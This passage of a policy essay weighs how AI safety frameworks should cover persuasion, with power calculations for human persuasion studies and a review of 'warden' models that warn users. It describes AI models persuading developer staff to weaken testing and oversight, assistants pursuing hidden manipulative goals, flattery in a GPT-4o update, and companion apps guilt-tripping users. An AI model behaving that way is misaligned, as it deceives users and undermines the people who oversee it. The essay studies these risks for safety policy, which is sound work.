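| None of the four | Emotional dependence on chatbots | Harm builds up over weeks and needs only modest ability |

A missing domain is the most common of the four failures. OpenAI and Anthropic chose not to cover persuasion, so the early arrival of persuasive capabilities explains when the gap opened but not why.

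Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's framework covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research, according to AGORA's summary of Google DeepMind (2024). Google DeepMind has since published a new version every seven to nine months, and added manipulation only in the second revision. At that pace, a developer can leave a newly recognised danger uncovered for more than half a year, even if the next version addresses it.

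Only the bundled triggers are inverted orderings in the strict sense. Compute thresholds fit the term poorly because compute isn't a capability, but they can also leave a persuasive model uncovered until it meets an unrelated condition.

### Should catastrophic-risk frameworks stay narrow?

The strongest defence of leaving out persuasion is that these frameworks exist to prevent catastrophes, and that adding social harms, which are slower and easier to reverse, would take attention from the dangers that need it most. OpenAI makes a version of this argument in a footnote to its 2025 framework, saying that a high bar for severe harm helps the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

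There is good evidence that changes in opinion are mostly reversible, since only about a seventh of the AI's effect remained in the long follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues.

Dilution is also a realistic worry, since companies that already score poorly on weapons and hacking may do worse with a longer list. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve company frameworks a median score of 18 percent, and the best, Anthropic's, scored 34 percent. They also note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, which gives companies a reason not to promise anything they can't measure.

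Acting too soon is also risky. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which early action can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed. OpenAI's 2023 persuasion scale is a fair example of acting early, since nobody knew how to test for its upper levels.

But how much attention persuasion takes depends on what a company must do about it. Publishing a test result takes far less than holding back a model. Some of the low scores also come from problems that persuasion testing would hardly affect. For instance, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, which persuasion researchers would not be responsible for fixing.

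The best argument against a narrow scope is that influence over people can weaken the response to every other risk. Voters choose the politicians who regulate AI, officials write and enforce the rules, and developers' staff run the tests and safeguards. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) argue in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that models could persuade these staff to weaken the testing, containment and oversight of AI.

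A hypothetical example shows why this could matter. Suppose laws and safeguards prevent 90 percent of the expected harm from weapons, hacking and the other listed risks. If persuasion injures nobody directly but lowers that figure to 85 percent, the harm that gets through rises from 10 to 15 percent of the total, a 50 percent increase.

Reversing a change of opinion also may not reverse its effects. If a chatbot persuades an official to drop a safety rule, the rule stays dropped after the official's opinion drifts back. Critics of OpenAI's decision add that people who have been persuaded may not want to undo the result.

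OpenAI already accepts this kind of reasoning for other abilities. In its framework, it warns that a model that can hack past technical safeguards could compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks". The framework's Research Categories also include abilities that "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards against tracked risks. Skill at persuading the people who operate those safeguards fits that description well.

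However, nobody has measured the effect the argument depends on. The large persuasion experiments recruited members of the public, not officials or AI company staff. The eight researchers Levy and colleagues surveyed disagreed widely about which situations were riskiest. The argument could also justify too much, because skill at law, lobbying or journalism might weaken the response to other risks. A framework that covered every such ability would no longer be narrow.

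The narrow view therefore seems right that a model's effect on public opinion is no reason to delay it. The view is much weaker when applied to influence over the people who run the safeguards, because they are a small group whose decisions affect every listed risk, and a developer can study them in its own offices. OpenAI could add this influence as a Research Category without changing its definition of severe harm.

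### Thresholds for abilities and limits on behaviour

Giving each ability its own threshold would fix bundled triggers, such as the one in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but each ability would then need its own test and set of safeguards. Separate thresholds would not have caught the GPT-4o update, because flattery is not a new ability.

False alarms depend on where the developer sets the threshold. Shanghai AI Lab's threshold flagged far more models when the listener was another model than when it was a person. A threshold at the level of professional canvassers would flag nearly every new release, because the leading models already exceed it in text. That could justify permanent safeguards, but developers couldn't use it to identify unusually persuasive releases.

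A limit on propensity restricts how often a model tries to manipulate people, whatever its ability. A limit on flattery would have caught the GPT-4o update before release, and a limit on guilt-tripping would have caught companion apps that try to stop users from leaving.

Akbulut and colleagues regard manipulation as a harm in itself, whether or not it succeeds, which is a reason for limiting manipulative behaviour even if the limits don't make a model less persuasive. They also point out that a developer can reliably observe a model's behaviour before release. However, they found no consistent link between manipulative behaviour and success, so counting manipulative tactics can't replace expensive human studies.

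A limit on tactics would therefore do little about persuasion in general. It might help more with health, the only subject where telling Gemini to manipulate people clearly made more of them switch sides.

Automated tests make this design easy to carry out, but they would raise many false alarms. If a developer allowed manipulative tactics in at most 10 percent of replies, Gemini without instructions to manipulate would pass when tested with real people and fail when tested with simulated ones. Google DeepMind (2026) argues that measuring efficacy and propensity together will help it build more targeted safeguards. That seems a better use of such measurements than enforcing a strict limit.

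### Acting on incidents

OpenAI chose to withdraw the GPT-4o update after seeing how it behaved in use. A formal incident trigger would have required the withdrawal, perhaps by a deadline. Such a trigger could also work for emotional dependence, which appears only after weeks of use. It could work for small models below the compute thresholds too, since complaints could prompt the European Commission to designate one.

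The drawback is that some harm has to happen first. In the uncovered-period formula, C can't come before D, so the gap lasts at least as long as detection and response take. Together they took days for the GPT-4o update. They could take months for dependence, and for a model that could persuade almost anyone, they might come too late.

Incident triggers also require somebody to monitor how people use the model. Monitoring costs money and reduces users' privacy, and it is impossible when people run the model on their own computers.

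Innocent events can look like incidents. A burst of similar political messages before an election could come from a covert campaign or from thousands of voters asking about the same debate. China's draft rules avoid some of this uncertainty by counting users, but under them a harmless language tutor with a human persona could need a security assessment just because it was popular. That false alarm is tolerable because an assessment is far less burdensome than a ban.

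### How many people a persuasion test needs

Repeating a human study after every major update could have detected that the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its predecessor. But people's opinions vary far more than one model's persuasiveness differs from the next's, so the study would need many participants to detect a small difference.

To compare two models, the number of people needed for each is

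n = 2σ²(1.96 + 0.84)² / δ²

where δ is the difference to detect, in points on the 100-point scale, and σ is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after allowing for what the researchers already know about them. The 1.96 limits false positives to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80 percent chance of finding a real difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) uses the same two settings to work out how many questions a benchmark needs to tell two models apart.

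Suppose raw ratings have a standard deviation of 28 points. The power analysis in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) assumes that background information explains half the variance in people's answers. The same assumption here gives a σ of about 20.

The British experiments suggest that this is realistic. Hackenburg and colleagues found a difference of 1.25 points between the March GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (p = 0.004), which implies a standard error of about 0.43 points. Their final study had 19,812 participants and four models, so if the groups were equal, each model had at most about 5,000 people and σ was at most about 22.

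They recruited 76,977 people in 159 days, an average of 484 a day. The last column of the table assumes the same pace.

| Difference to detect | People per model | People for both models | Days of recruitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3.5 points, as with the GPT-4o update | 513 | 1,026 | 2 |
| 1.6 points, as with ten times the computation | 2,450 | 4,900 | 10 |
| 1 point | 6,280 | 12,560 | 26 |
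| 0.5 points | 25,120 | 50,240 | 104 |

Anthropic reported manipulation tests for new models in April, July and September 2026, so there were two or three months between releases. A study that can detect a one-point difference could be finished in that time, with some left for analysis. If participants earned £10 an hour for a 20-minute session, payments would total about £42,000, which a leading developer can easily afford. A study that can detect a half-point difference would not be finished before the next model came out.

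Academic research is slower. Chen, Kalla and Le launched the first experiment for *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) in August 2025, with 12,988 participants. New models soon overtook the ones they were testing, so they ran a second experiment that November with 6,157 more people. Claude Opus 4.5 came out later that month, too late to include. Their paper is dated March 2026, seven months after the first experiment began and a month after the release of Claude Opus 4.6. A regulator that relied on published studies would usually be reading about older models.

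Testing a model with only one instruction may also not be enough. In the same research, Chen and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to use facts and evidence, the instruction that worked best in the British experiments. This increased the share of people taking the model's side by 12.7 percentage points, compared with 17.1 points when they simply told it to persuade. A developer that tested only the facts-and-evidence instruction would have underestimated the model's persuasiveness by about a quarter.

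Testing several subjects and countries, as Akbulut and colleagues recommend, soon becomes impractical. Three subjects in three countries would need nine one-point studies, with about 113,000 people in total. At the British pace, recruitment would take nearly eight months. If persuasiveness had not changed, there would still be about a 20 percent chance that at least one of the nine studies showed a false increase.

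Small studies have the opposite problem. In Google's manipulation test for Gemini 3 Pro, 421 people talked to the model. With the σ assumed here, a comparison of two groups that size would miss a gain of 3.5 points more than a quarter of the time. Google mainly counted whether people changed sides or acted, and detecting differences in those counts usually requires even larger groups. A study like this that finds no significant increase over the previous model rules out only a large increase.

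As a practical compromise, the developer could run a one-point study on a single subject after each major update and rotate the subjects and countries. It would sometimes miss a change that affected only investment advice in India, for example, but it would have comparable figures for every model.

### Warning the user

A different approach is to help the person in the conversation. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, tested a second model that reads a chat as it happens and privately warns the user about manipulation. This "warden" can't block or change messages. 120 people each made four decisions, such as whom to hire, where to invest and whether to give a coding assistant access to their files. In two of the four conversations, the assistant had a hidden goal.

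The manipulative assistant got its way 65.4 percent of the time without a warden and 30.4 percent of the time with one. The warden was an older and weaker model than the manipulator. It helped least with hiring, where the 19-point drop could be due to chance.

In simulated conversations, with a model playing the user, even weak wardens reduced the manipulator's success rate from 34.7 to 13.5 percent, and wardens as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8 percent. A user might therefore get most of the protection from a small model running on their own computer, which would also keep the conversation private. The 16,212 simulated conversations cost $1,050, or about six cents each, including the cost of the other models.

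The warden also made people wary of honest assistants, whose success in guiding users to the right decision fell by 8.6 percentage points in the human experiment and 14.8 points in the simulations. In the hiring task, the warden too often misclassified ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user.

This matters because most conversations are probably honest. If 10 of every 1,000 conversations were manipulative, the results from the human experiment imply that a warden would prevent about 3.5 bad decisions and spoil about 85 good ones. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the warden does more good than harm only when at least one conversation in five is manipulative.

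The two mistakes often aren't equally harmful. People who became wary of the honest coding assistant usually offered it less access rather than none, while a dishonest one could read everything in their home directory. It would make sense to turn on a warden for investments, large purchases and requests for access, and leave it off for recipes.

A warden might have caught the chatbot promoting sponsored books. In that case, a warning and a "Sponsored" label barely changed what people chose. Advice about what the chatbot is doing at that moment may work better than a general label, but nobody has compared the two directly. A warden doesn't need the developer's cooperation, so it could also protect people from models below the compute thresholds.

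The warnings are less likely to help with flattery or emotional dependence. Wachowiak and colleagues tested assistants that were steering people towards a particular decision, while a sycophantic chatbot mostly agrees with what the user already thinks. Someone attached to a companion chatbot might also ignore the warnings or turn them off.
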